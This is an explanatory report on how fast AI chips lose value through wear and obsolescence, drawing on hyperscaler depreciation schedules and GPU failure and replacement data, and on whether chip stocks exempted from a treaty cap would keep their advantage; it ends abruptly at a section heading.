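# How fast AI chips lose their value, and whether that ends the advantage of stocks exempted from a treaty cap

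## Exempted chip stocks and the different lives of a chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The research institute Epoch AI ranks these chips as the most important physical input to training and running AI systems (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). People who want an international agreement on AI therefore often start with the hardware.

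A treaty could limit the new chips that anyone may make or buy. The easiest way to handle chips already in data centres is to let their owners keep them, which would give a lead to countries with large stocks. Some people expect that lead to be short-lived because AI chips age within a few years. Others reply that chips age mainly because better ones arrive, so a limit on new chips would keep the old ones valuable and could protect the lead for much longer.

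### Why a stock of chips gives an advantage

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and a developer with more chips can do more of them in a month. Running the finished model for users (inference) takes further computation for every answer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats computing power, or compute, as a core determinant of AI capabilities. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME while criticising a new US rule on chip exports that limited access to advanced chips had been the primary constraint on China's AI progress. Algorithms and data matter too, so having more chips does not guarantee a lead in AI, but a large shortage of chips is hard to make up for.

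Holdings of AI chips are very uneven. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of data, estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. It also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A treaty that exempted everything in place on its starting date would therefore have a few incumbents, who hold large stocks when the cap begins, and many latecomers, who hold small ones.

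The owner of a chip and its user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. An Epoch AI analyst's best guess is that the two and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 20 million in all. An exemption tied to ownership would go mostly to the companies that rent chips out.

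The "H100-equivalent" in such counts is a unit of speed that lets analysts add up different chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format.

### Caps, freezes and grandfathering

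A cap on new chips limits the AI chips that parties can make or acquire after a set date. A cap of zero is a freeze. Negotiators can set the cap as a number of chips per year (a count quota) or as an amount of total computing power (a compute quota). A count quota still lets computing power grow if each year's chips are faster than the last.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible cap in which governments would agree on national production quotas and divide them among their chipmakers. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. The model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled substances. Regulators could raise or lower the chip quotas as risks, demand and existing hardware stockpiles changed.

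A freeze would be blunter, though perhaps easier to police. The supply chain is so narrow that governments could, in the worst case, halt production altogether, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need, and no alternative exists at comparable scale.

Either rule needs a definition of an AI chip, and that definition is less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the criteria of US export controls, which are total performance, performance density, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. The same report warns that if developers learned to pool ordinary gaming chips for large training runs, a lot of hardware outside the definition would start to count.

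Grandfathering means exempting what someone held before a rule took effect from the limit the rule sets. The exempted stock is the AI chips that a state or company may keep under such an exemption. Chips exempt from the cap can still be inspected. For example, Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres in private hands but have their chips monitored.

Negotiators have several reasons to exempt existing chips. Old chips are harder to trace than new ones, which inspectors can follow from the factory. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require location tracking on the next generation of chips, but chips already spread among many small owners are difficult to collect. Confiscation is also expensive. In the United States, Scher and colleagues note, a government that seized private chips for a public purpose would owe compensation under the Constitution's Takings Clause.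 The same draft treaty rejects destroying all the chips, partly because the world would lose the useful work they do.

The treaty most needs the signatures of the countries with the most chips, and those countries have little reason to give up what they own. They may not sign without an exemption, which is why how long it lasts matters so much.

### Four lives of one chip

People who disagree about how long an AI chip lasts are often measuring different things. Suppose a company buys an accelerator in January 2027 and uses it to train its most advanced model. Two years later, the company moves that work to newer chips and rents the old one out to answer users' questions. The chip's value in the company's accounts reaches zero in January 2033, but in 2035 it still brings in more than its electricity costs. This chip lasted two years if we count only its time training the most advanced model,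 six years by the company's accounts, and more than eight if we count as long as it earns more than its electricity costs.

The six years are the chip's accounting life, the number of years over which the company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. The end of this period doesn't affect the hardware. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed about six years for chips and servers, the South China Morning Post reported.

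A chip's physical life is the time until it fails and nobody can repair it at an acceptable cost. Tim DeStefano, a researcher at Georgetown University's business school, puts it at five to ten years in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), a press article on the finances of the AI boom.

Economic life is the time for which running the chip earns more than it costs to run. Let p be the price of a unit of the chip's output, q the amount it produces in an hour, and c the hourly cost of electricity, cooling and upkeep. The owner has reason to keep the chip on as long as

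p × q > c.

This test excludes the purchase price because the owner has already spent that money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) applies the same test to the H100, which is worth almost nothing once power and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output, whatever the depreciation schedule shows. DeStefano estimates an economic life of three to five years, well short of his figure for physical life.

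Frontier life is how long a chip stays competitive for training the most advanced models. In the same press article, David Bader, a professor of data science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, puts it at 18 to 24 months, followed by about five more years of value for inference. Experts who spoke to CNN for *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) gave estimates from 18 months to three years.

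These are opinions. Epoch AI measured a longer life by finding when each chip design was last used to train one of the ten largest AI models at the time, ranked by training computation. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that had dropped out of such work, the median was 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

The gap is smaller than it looks. Epoch AI measures from when a design goes on sale to when the developer publishes the model. A company that buys two years after the design goes on sale gets only the remaining time, and publication can come months after training ends. Five designs are also a small sample. Still, the measurement makes it hard to treat 18 months as a general rule.

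Chips that are no longer used to train frontier models mostly move to other work. Analysts at SiliconANGLE (2025), a trade publication, describe a cascade in which chips pass from training to less demanding work that still earns revenue. They think this supports longer useful lives than the two or three years that many commentators assume. An exempted chip that no longer trains leading models may be less worrying for a treaty, but it is still part of the stock, and its owner can use it for other work to free a newer chip for training.

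### Wear and obsolescence

A chip loses value through wear and obsolescence. Wear is the damage that heat and strain do to its parts until it fails. Obsolescence occurs when something newer does the same work more cheaply. If newer chips stop arriving, only wear continues.

In the inequality above, wear lowers q, the chip's output, or raises c, the cost of keeping it going. Newer chips elsewhere lower p, the price of that output, without changing the old chip's q or c. Suppose a chip earns $2 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run (invented figures). If newer chips push the price of its output down by four-fifths, it earns 40 cents an hour, and the owner may as well switch it off even though nothing in it has broken.

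The four lives depend on these two processes to very different degrees. Physical life depends on wear. Frontier life depends almost entirely on obsolescence, since "competitive" means competitive with what other developers are using. If nobody had anything newer than an H100, the largest training runs would use H100s, however old they were. Economic life depends on both processes, and accounting life is a company's forecast of them for its books. The usual estimates of frontier and economic life come from a market in which better chips kept coming, so they don't directly apply to a world with a freeze.

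Estimates of how fast chips wear out are far apart. Bader puts GPU failures at about 9% a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a rate of 0.3 a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. If no failed chips were repaired or replaced, Bader's rate would leave 47% of a stock after eight years and the *GATE* rate about 9%. The rate that matters for an exempted stock is attrition, the share of chips permanently lost each year. Both figures probably overstate it, because many failures can be repaired.

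### Two opposed claims

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that chips age too fast to be worth hoarding. He writes that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile" because rapid technical improvement makes earlier generations out of date within years or even months, so companies must keep buying to stay competitive.

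Belfield makes that remark while proposing a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would refuse to export advanced chips to states that do not meet agreed safeguards. He is responding to the objection that such a state could stockpile chips before the restrictions began. Belfield argues that the stockpile would not help for long, because everyone else would keep upgrading.

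The argument is a good one in that setting. According to Epoch AI, the compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at that pace, a country that added no chips would have about a sixth of its original share after two years, even if none of its chips broke.

Scher and colleagues also think chips typically have a lifecycle of only a few years, so they expect chip sales to have a relatively short-term effect on a country's capacity to develop AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes a lifetime of around three years, or a new generation every two, and argues that this "inbuilt planned obsolescence" helps security because attackers have less time to exploit a flaw in any one design.

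Belfield's claim could be extended to a cap that binds everyone, though he discusses a different case. Someone making that argument could say that chips would still wear out under any treaty, that most caps would let some new chips through, and that chips made outside the treaty would keep improving. On this view, the exemption is a concession that shrinks every year, so negotiators should grant it and spend their effort on something else.

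The opposing claim is that a cap removes the competition that makes old chips obsolete, because under a freeze no newer chips arrive to push p down. If demand for AI services keeps growing while supply cannot, p may rise, and an owner who would have scrapped a chip in its fifth year has good reason to repair it and keep using it. Frontier life also lengthens, because rivals are stuck with the same generation. The argument requires only that chips wear out slowly compared with how fast newer chips would have made them obsolete without the cap.

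*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has material for both sides. It considers a compute reserve, a public body that would buy up new chips and control their release to slow AI progress. Chips in the reserve would lose value as hardware improved, which is Belfield's point. But the purchases would leave access to existing compute untouched and would probably raise the cost of compute, which would favour whoever already has some. A treaty that stopped hardware progress would remove the stated cause of the loss in value.

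How quickly exempted chips lose their advantage therefore depends largely on who can still get better chips after the cap begins. If non-members can, or if a count quota admits faster models each year, exempted chips will still become obsolete, but more slowly. Under a strict freeze that applies to everyone, only wear erodes the advantage, and published figures for the rate of wear differ by a factor of three. A treaty could prevent even that erosion by including a replacement right, which is permission to acquire a new chip when an exempted one is retired. An incumbent could then keep its stock at full size indefinitely, and make it more powerful if the replacement may be a newer model.

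## How long companies say their AI servers last

The companies that own most AI chips now spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, and these are the easiest figures to find for how long a chip lasts. A negotiator might assume that an exempted stock would lose its value in that time. The investor Michael Burry thinks the true figure is two or three years, which would make an exemption look even more harmless. Whether either figure is useful for a treaty depends on how companies choose the period for their accounts.

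### How depreciation works

Depreciation is the share of a machine's cost that its owner records as an expense in each year of the machine's accounting life. Cloud companies generally charge the same amount every year, which is straight-line depreciation:

annual depreciation = (cost − residual value) ÷ useful life

Accountants call a machine's accounting life its useful life. Residual value is what the owner expects to recover by selling the machine at the end of that life.

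Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, uses the example of a $40,000 chip in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). If the owner assumes a four-year life and no residual value, the chip adds $10,000 a year to its reported expenses. The same calculation for three and six years gives the following figures, where book value is cost minus the depreciation charged so far.

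| Useful life | Yearly charge | Book value after two years | Book value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $13,333 | $0 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 years | $6,667 | $26,667 | $20,000 |

In every row, the owner spends $40,000 and eventually reports $40,000 of expense. Assuming a longer life only moves expense to later years, so reported profits are higher at first and lower afterwards.

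Two companies' yearly depreciation charges may be much closer than their chips' useful lives suggest, because the charges also depend on residual value, the amount each company expects to get for a chip when it stops using it. Steve Cooper makes this point in *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), an article for the investor website The Footnotes Analyst. ("Hyperscalers" are the largest cloud and AI infrastructure companies.) Suppose one company plans to sell a $40,000 chip after three years for $20,000, while another plans to run the same chip for six years and scrap it for nothing. Both would charge $6,667 a year.

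Companies habitually depreciate servers in equal yearly amounts, but US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including ones that charge more in the early years, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). The article cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Equal yearly charges over six years leave half the cost on the books after three, so resale prices seem to have fallen at least a little faster than book value.

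Depreciation begins when equipment goes into service. The hyperscalers have more than $100 billion of assets under construction, according to the same article, and none of that has started to depreciate. A chip that a company already owned when a treaty took effect could therefore have its whole accounting life ahead of it.

### The owner's plans set the number

Cooper explains that under both US and international accounting rules, an asset's useful life is the period over which the company itself expects to use it. Two companies can therefore buy identical chips, plan to use them for different lengths of time, and correctly report different useful lives.

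Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, explains the US rules in *Depreciation of GPUs* (2025). The accounting standard describes depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation". She also quotes the accounting firm PwC's guidance that an asset's useful life may differ from its economic and physical lives. So the people who write and apply depreciation schedules do not claim that the schedules show when a chip stops paying for itself or when it breaks.

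Physical conditions affect the estimate. Usvyatsky notes that a company training models around the clock may wear out its chips faster than one that mostly runs finished models, and steadier temperatures probably reduce failures. She concludes that the useful life of GPU servers is best understood as a range.

Companies can revise the estimate when they learn more, and their auditors must accept the revision. A revision changes future charges but not past accounts. After two years on a six-year schedule, the $40,000 chip has $26,667 left on the books. If the owner now decides that the chip will last four years in total, it charges that amount over the next two years, or $13,333 a year.

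Extending a chip's schedule has the opposite effect. After two years on a four-year schedule, $20,000 of the chip's cost remains. If the owner extends the schedule to six years, it spreads that sum over the four years left and charges $5,000 a year. The charge for an identical chip that was on a six-year schedule from the start is $6,667 a year. A company that has just lengthened its schedule therefore reports lower costs for a while than one that always used the longer life. Cooper sees this treatment of revisions as one of two real weaknesses in the rules.

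Cooper also complains that US rules, unlike international ones, do not require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. Under international rules, an airline would depreciate an airframe separately from parts with different lives. Suppose an installation contains $60,000 of chips that will last four years and $40,000 of other equipment that will last ten (invented figures). Depreciating them separately would produce a charge of $19,000 in each of the first four years, while a single six-year schedule would produce a charge of $16,667. Cooper thinks early depreciation on AI infrastructure may well be too low for this reason, even where managers estimate lives honestly.

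The published useful lives also cover much more than AI chips. Usvyatsky points out that when Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their depreciation schedules between 2022 and 2024, their assumptions covered servers and networking equipment as a class, in data centres that often contained mostly ordinary processors. The companies later applied the same schedules to GPUs. She thinks the fair criticism is that they did not review the schedules once GPUs made up more of the fleet.

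### From three years to six, and partly back

Alphabet and Microsoft assumed in 2020 that their servers would last three years, and by the end of 2025 they assumed six, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Meta also assumed as little as three years in 2020.

Other companies' filings give the exact dates and effects of changes to their servers' estimated useful lives. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 cover its most recent change, and Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists the earlier ones. Stephen Clapham, who trains professional investors, quotes the Oracle and Meta filings in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025).

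| Company | In effect from | Change in useful life | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Between 2020 and 2025 | 3 to 6 years | – | Slashdot |
| Microsoft | Between 2020 and 2025 | 3 to 6 years | – | Slashdot |
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers 4 to 5 years; networking equipment 5 to 6 | 2022 depreciation $3.6 billion lower | Hudson Labs |
| Oracle | June 2022 | Servers 4 to 5 years | Fiscal 2023 operating expenses $434 million lower | Clapham |
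| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers 5 to 6 years | 2024 depreciation $3.2 billion lower | Hudson Labs |
| Oracle | June 2024 | Servers and networking equipment 5 to 6 years | Fiscal 2025 operating expenses $733 million lower | Clapham |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment 6 to 5 years | 2025 depreciation $1.4 billion higher | Amazon |
| Meta | January 2025 | Certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years | Forecast: 2025 depreciation about $2.9 billion lower | Clapham |

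Every change before 2025 lengthened the schedule. Clapham thinks competition contributed, since even a cautious finance chief felt pressure to follow rivals whose longer schedules made their profits look better. Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to improvements in its hardware, software and data centre designs.

Amazon then partly reversed course. After a study of its equipment that it finished in late 2024, it cut the life of some of it from six years to five, starting in 2025. It cited the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. It also decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, and recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024, though some accounts place that charge next to the 2025 change. Amazon expected the early retirements to reduce its 2025 operating income by about another $600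 million.

The shorter life became more expensive as Amazon bought more equipment. It added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025, $280 million in the second and $392 million in the third, according to Hudson Labs. The full-year total implies about $510 million for the fourth.

Meta lengthened its schedule in the same reporting season. The two companies ended up with similar schedules, although commentators often contrast their decisions. Meta uses five and a half years for most of its servers, and Amazon uses five or six depending on the equipment. According to the business newspaper Mint, Meta's change added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, or about 4%.

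Clapham finds the two companies' figures hard to reconcile. Amazon had far more equipment than Meta and changed some of its depreciation schedules by a full year, yet the effect was smaller. Amazon may have shortened the life of only some of its equipment, or much of its older equipment may already have reached a book value of zero, with no cost left to depreciate. Clapham suspected that the early quarterly figures understated the lasting effect, and the rise in charges later in 2025 is consistent with that.

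Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* reports that in July 2026 Microsoft announced an accounting change that lengthened the useful life of its data centres and office buildings from 15 years to 25. The change did not apply to the chips inside the buildings. CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* describes the change as spreading data centre leases over a longer period. More of those leases will now fall outside reported capital spending, which lowered Microsoft's forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its plans stayed the same. In September 2026 Cooper still described server lives of five or six years as the norm.

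The doubling of stated server lifetimes since 2020 partly reflects managers' decisions about how long to keep equipment that still worked. Amazon changed that period for some of its equipment after a single year. Better designs may also explain some of the increase, but it probably doesn't show that companies found servers survive twice as long.

### The $176 billion dispute

Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, drew wider attention to the subject in November 2025. He accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". The companies write off Nvidia-based equipment over five or six years, but he thinks its economic life is only two or three because Nvidia releases new chips so quickly.

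Burry's estimate averages about $59 billion a year, which is large even for these companies. The five biggest hyperscalers together reported $104 billion of depreciation for 2025, according to Mint. Their depreciation is rising quickly, so the estimate would be smaller relative to depreciation in the years it covers.

Growth matters to his argument in another way. On the $40,000 chip, a six-year schedule charges $20,000 less than a three-year one over the first three years, then $20,000 more over the next three. A company that bought the same number of chips every year at the same price would eventually report the same total depreciation each year on either schedule, because the lower charges on its newer chips would offset the continuing charges on its older ones. A fast-growing company has many more new chips than old ones, so the six-year schedule keeps its reported costs lower while the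 growth lasts. If it has to retire the chips after three years, it must immediately record the remaining $20,000 on each as a loss.

Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts, arguing that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years based on how long they have seen the chips last and how heavily they use them, according to the National Law Review, citing CNBC. Nvidia also rejected comparisons with the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Nvidia has an interest in the answer, since customers can justify paying more for chips they expect to last longer. Burry disputes these same depreciation schedules, so they cannot settle the argument. Records of how long customers actually kept their chips running would be much better evidence.

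Microsoft reports a six-year useful life for the servers and GPUs in its data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract to customers for most of their useful life. Such contracts make Microsoft more likely to earn its money back and move part of the risk of obsolescence to customers, who may still be paying for old chips after better ones become available.

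Cooper is not convinced that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. He argues that differences between companies prove little, because the rules require each company to base its estimate on its own plans, and that residual values reduce the effect on profits. Managers also have a reason to be realistic, because an overlong estimate eventually leads to higher charges or a loss that they must explain to investors. He cites Amazon's $920 million charge as an example of changed expectations affecting reported results.

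That last incentive may be weaker than it sounds. Cooper himself notes that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they present to investors. By the time a loss appears, the company has already reported several years of higher profits, and the managers who chose the schedule may have left.

Usvyatsky answers the charge of fraud on legal grounds. To call an old estimate an error, a critic would have to show that it was unreasonable given the information available at the time or that the company did not follow the accounting rules, not just that the company later changed it. She still expects companies that assume GPUs last six years to follow Amazon and shorten that estimate.

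The evidence so far fits her position better than Burry's. Amazon had examined its equipment closely and had good reason to cite the speed of AI development, yet it settled on five years. Burry's two to three years is closer to press estimates of how long a chip stays in the largest training runs than to how long its owner can use it. But Amazon's figure covers a mix of servers, so it does not rule out a shorter life for GPUs alone.

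Burry's lifespan of two to three years for AI servers depends on Nvidia continuing to release better chips, so it would not apply under a strict freeze, even if he is right about profits in 2026.

### Rajgopal's study of Meta

Investors have little information to settle the dispute. Mint reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not show depreciation separately in their income statements, and a US rule that will require more detail does not take effect for most companies until 2028. Rajgopal tried to find out how much an outsider could learn by reconstructing Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data, and he set out his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals and did not rent computing power to customers, which made its accounts easier to interpret.

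He argues that the public debate mixes up three separate questions. The first is whether companies spread the cost of chips over too many years, which would overstate their profits. The second is whether they spend enough to keep their competitive position, which can cost more than the depreciation they report. The third is whether the chips earn more than the same money could have earned elsewhere.

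Knowing that a chip still works in its seventh year is not enough to answer any of these questions. Its owner may have depreciated it sensibly and still made a bad investment, and the owner may also need to buy many new chips to keep up with rivals while the old ones run without trouble. Rajgopal adds that replacing chips quickly does not show that the old ones lost their value.

His questions are about profits and returns, but a treaty deals with how much computing its parties can do. An old chip that never earns back what it cost can still train a model, so it still counts towards its owner's computing capacity.

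Rajgopal also separates several measures that people often use interchangeably, and a freeze would affect them differently. Historical cost is what the company paid for the chip, so a freeze wouldn't change it. Value in use is what the chip will earn in the owner's business, and exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today. Both of these could rise if demand for computing kept growing and nobody could buy new chips.

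Replacement value is what it would cost now to buy the same amount of useful work. Rajgopal considers it the direct measure of obsolescence. It normally falls fast because newer chips do the work more cheaply, but under a freeze, new chips would no longer lower it. His remaining measure is maintenance spending, the amount a company must spend to keep its competitive position. Much of that now goes to newer chips. Under a freeze, it would go mainly to repairs, and a company could spend far less because its rivals could not upgrade either.

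A specialist has to piece together one company's fleet from scattered disclosures, so treaty inspectors cannot expect to find the number and age of exempted chips in its annual report. They would need an inventory that lists each chip's model, its location and the date it entered service.

### What a schedule means for a treaty deadline

A sunset clause ends a rule or an exemption on a date fixed in advance. People who expect the exemption for old chips to expire by itself are in effect treating chip ageing as a sunset clause, and a six-year depreciation schedule looks like a convenient estimate of the end date.

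But hardware can keep working after its accounting life ends. Clapham infers from the size of Meta's asset base and its yearly depreciation charges that some of the company's servers had been depreciated to zero but were still among its assets.

Under a freeze, companies would probably not keep the six-year schedule. They chose it when they could buy better chips whenever they wanted. Amazon shortened its schedule because technology was moving faster, and a strict freeze would mostly remove that reason. With no newer chips to buy, the owner of a $40,000 chip on a six-year schedule might decide after two years to keep it for ten. It would then spread the remaining $26,667 over eight years and charge $3,333 a year. This would be a proper use of the rules, because the owner's real plans had changed.

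Software could lengthen the period further. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says his company uses software to run even the latest models on its existing fleet, and that this gives the equipment its long life. A cap on hardware would not stop companies from improving their software. In the test for economic life, better software raises q, the output of an old chip.

Negotiators could still write six years into a treaty, but they would be choosing a date on which owners must switch off chips that may work fine. If an exemption instead lasted until a chip's book value reached zero, two owners of identical chips could have to switch them off in different years, and each could postpone the date by planning to use its chips for longer. Auditors would have little reason to object, since a longer life would be the more accurate estimate under a freeze.

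## How often AI chips fail and how long repaired fleets run

If a freeze kept newer chips off the market, owners would have good reason to run their old ones until they broke. Published estimates of failure rates range from under 1% of GPUs a year to nearly all of them within three years. Much of the disagreement arises because sources count different events. One may count every crashed program, while another counts only the chips that operators replaced.

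### What breaks

In a data centre GPU, the processor sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package, and solder joins the package to a circuit board. Other components on the board supply power at the right voltage. A heat sink or liquid-cooled plate carries heat away, and data links connect the GPU to neighbouring GPUs and to the server's ordinary processor, the CPU.

GPU memory fails gradually. Error-correcting circuits repair a single flipped bit, but they can only detect a double flip, which usually stops the running program. The GPU can then swap the faulty row of memory for a spare. The A100 and H100 can each do this up to 512 times, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The swap fails when no suitable spare row is left, and the operators replace GPUs on which this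 keeps happening.

A GPU warms up when a heavy job starts and cools when it ends. Because its materials expand by different amounts, each cycle strains the solder and connectors. Over thousands of cycles, joints can crack and contacts can loosen. The server may then lose its connection to the GPU, a fault engineers call "falling off the bus".

Constant heat also speeds up slow damage to a chip's wiring and insulation and to the components that supply its power. Engineers often model this with the Arrhenius equation:

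rate of damage ∝ exp(−E ÷ kT)

T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to start the damaging process. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, as is commonly assumed, cooling a part from 80°C to 70°C roughly halves the rate.

Field evidence on whether heat harms GPUs is mixed. In the Titan supercomputer, each cabinet held GPUs in three stacked cages, and temperature varied with height. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of Titan's records, found that GPUs in the top cage were less likely to survive than those in the bottom one. But *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or workload across 10,693 GPUs at three newer supercomputers. That study looked only at memory and had roughly a year of records from each machine, while Titan's records cover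 nearly seven years, which gives slow damage more time to appear.

The cooling system seems to cause few stoppages. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Cooling faults caused two of them, network switches or cables caused 36, and HBM, the largest single cause, caused 155.

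### Restarts, repairs and lost chips

After a failure, an operator may only need to restart the program or reset the GPU. Sometimes a technician has to reseat a connector or replace a part. The attrition rate of an exempted stock should count only chips that none of these fixes can restore.

Engineers who run training jobs classify failures differently. *Leto* (2026), which describes a system for resuming interrupted training, calls a failure "hardware-operable" if the job can continue on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. It calls all other failures "fatal", including faults that a reset would clear. Most failures may be minor even by this strict test. *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures.

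On Delta, critical errors were far more common than chip replacements. Its 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days of normal operation, an average of one every 154 hours per server. The operators replaced four A100s over the same period.

A single faulty chip can also produce most of the errors in a log. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, included the machine's testing phase and counted more than 38,000 memory errors of one serious type, 99% of them from one GPU.

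### The 9% figure from Llama 3

The best-known failure rate for modern AI chips comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models. The largest model trained for 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times, figures that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats in its own study of a smaller cluster. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. A yearly rate follows:

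(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

This rate matches David Bader's estimate that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. The rate is an upper bound on permanent losses because it counts all 220 interruptions as dead chips. Some of those GPUs presumably worked again after a reset or repair, and some may have caused more than one interruption. In Meta's later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers.

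The bound applies to nearly new H100s under heavy load, and it could be too low for older ones. It also leaves out any GPU that failed a health check before joining the job.

Later figures for interruptions vary widely. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on the 32,000-GPU job. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 10 a year per 100 GPUs, compared with 17 in the Llama 3 run. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about a third of the interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job, or roughly 3 a year per 100 GPUs. But the same paper reports a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or about 29 a year per 100. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 22 a year per 100.

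According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, IBM has reported failure rates of 2–5% a month for hardware in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Over a year that would be far above Meta's 9%. But a server contains many parts besides GPUs, so a rate for hardware in general is weak evidence of how many AI chips failed permanently.

### How many GPUs operators replace

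Replacement records come much closer to permanent loss. Two recent studies give them for three types of GPU.

| Study | GPUs | Period | GPUs replaced | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | 895 days | 4 | 0.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | 146 days | 2 | 0.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 V100s | 1 year | 1 | 0.8% |

The V100s are the most relevant to an ageing stock. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster entirely from second-hand parts and ran language models on it for users for a year. Nvidia's V100 design was about six years old when they bought the cards in 2024. They recorded 58 incidents, cleared 50 with resets, and in the other eight replaced five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Their device failure rate of 6.25% a year counts all eight parts, so it is much too high for GPUs alone.

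The team stress-tested the used cards first and removed the weak ones, so the cluster looked more reliable than an unsorted batch would have. With only one failure among 128 cards, the true rate could also easily be several times higher. Together, the three groups lost seven GPUs in about 1,470 GPU-years, or about 0.5% a year.

Delta's chips also ran under mild conditions. The system used liquid cooling, and its GPUs ran at about 40°C at average load. The A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%, while a company training a large model would work its chips harder. The counts also exclude an initial testing phase, when critical errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators replaced defective hardware. This exclusion matters less for a treaty, because most exempted chips would already have passed through this early period.

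Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100s as on the A100s, and memory faults led to both H100 replacements. Cui and colleagues attribute the higher error rate mainly to the H100's larger memory, 96 gigabytes against the A100's 40. They suspect that a lower signalling voltage and a larger number of memory stacks, which makes heat harder to remove, also contributed. Nvidia's newer B200 has 192 gigabytes. If errors keep rising with capacity, the newest chips in an exempted stock could fail more often than these studies suggest, but public replacement records for them are scarce.

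Zhu and colleagues' data support a low failure rate for memory, at least in A100-generation GPUs. At each of their three sites, fewer than 0.53% of GPUs had a double-bit error during the study. But the rate of these errors was more than 2,500 times higher at one site than at another, so data from a single data centre cannot give a reliable rate for a whole country's stock.

### What happened on Titan

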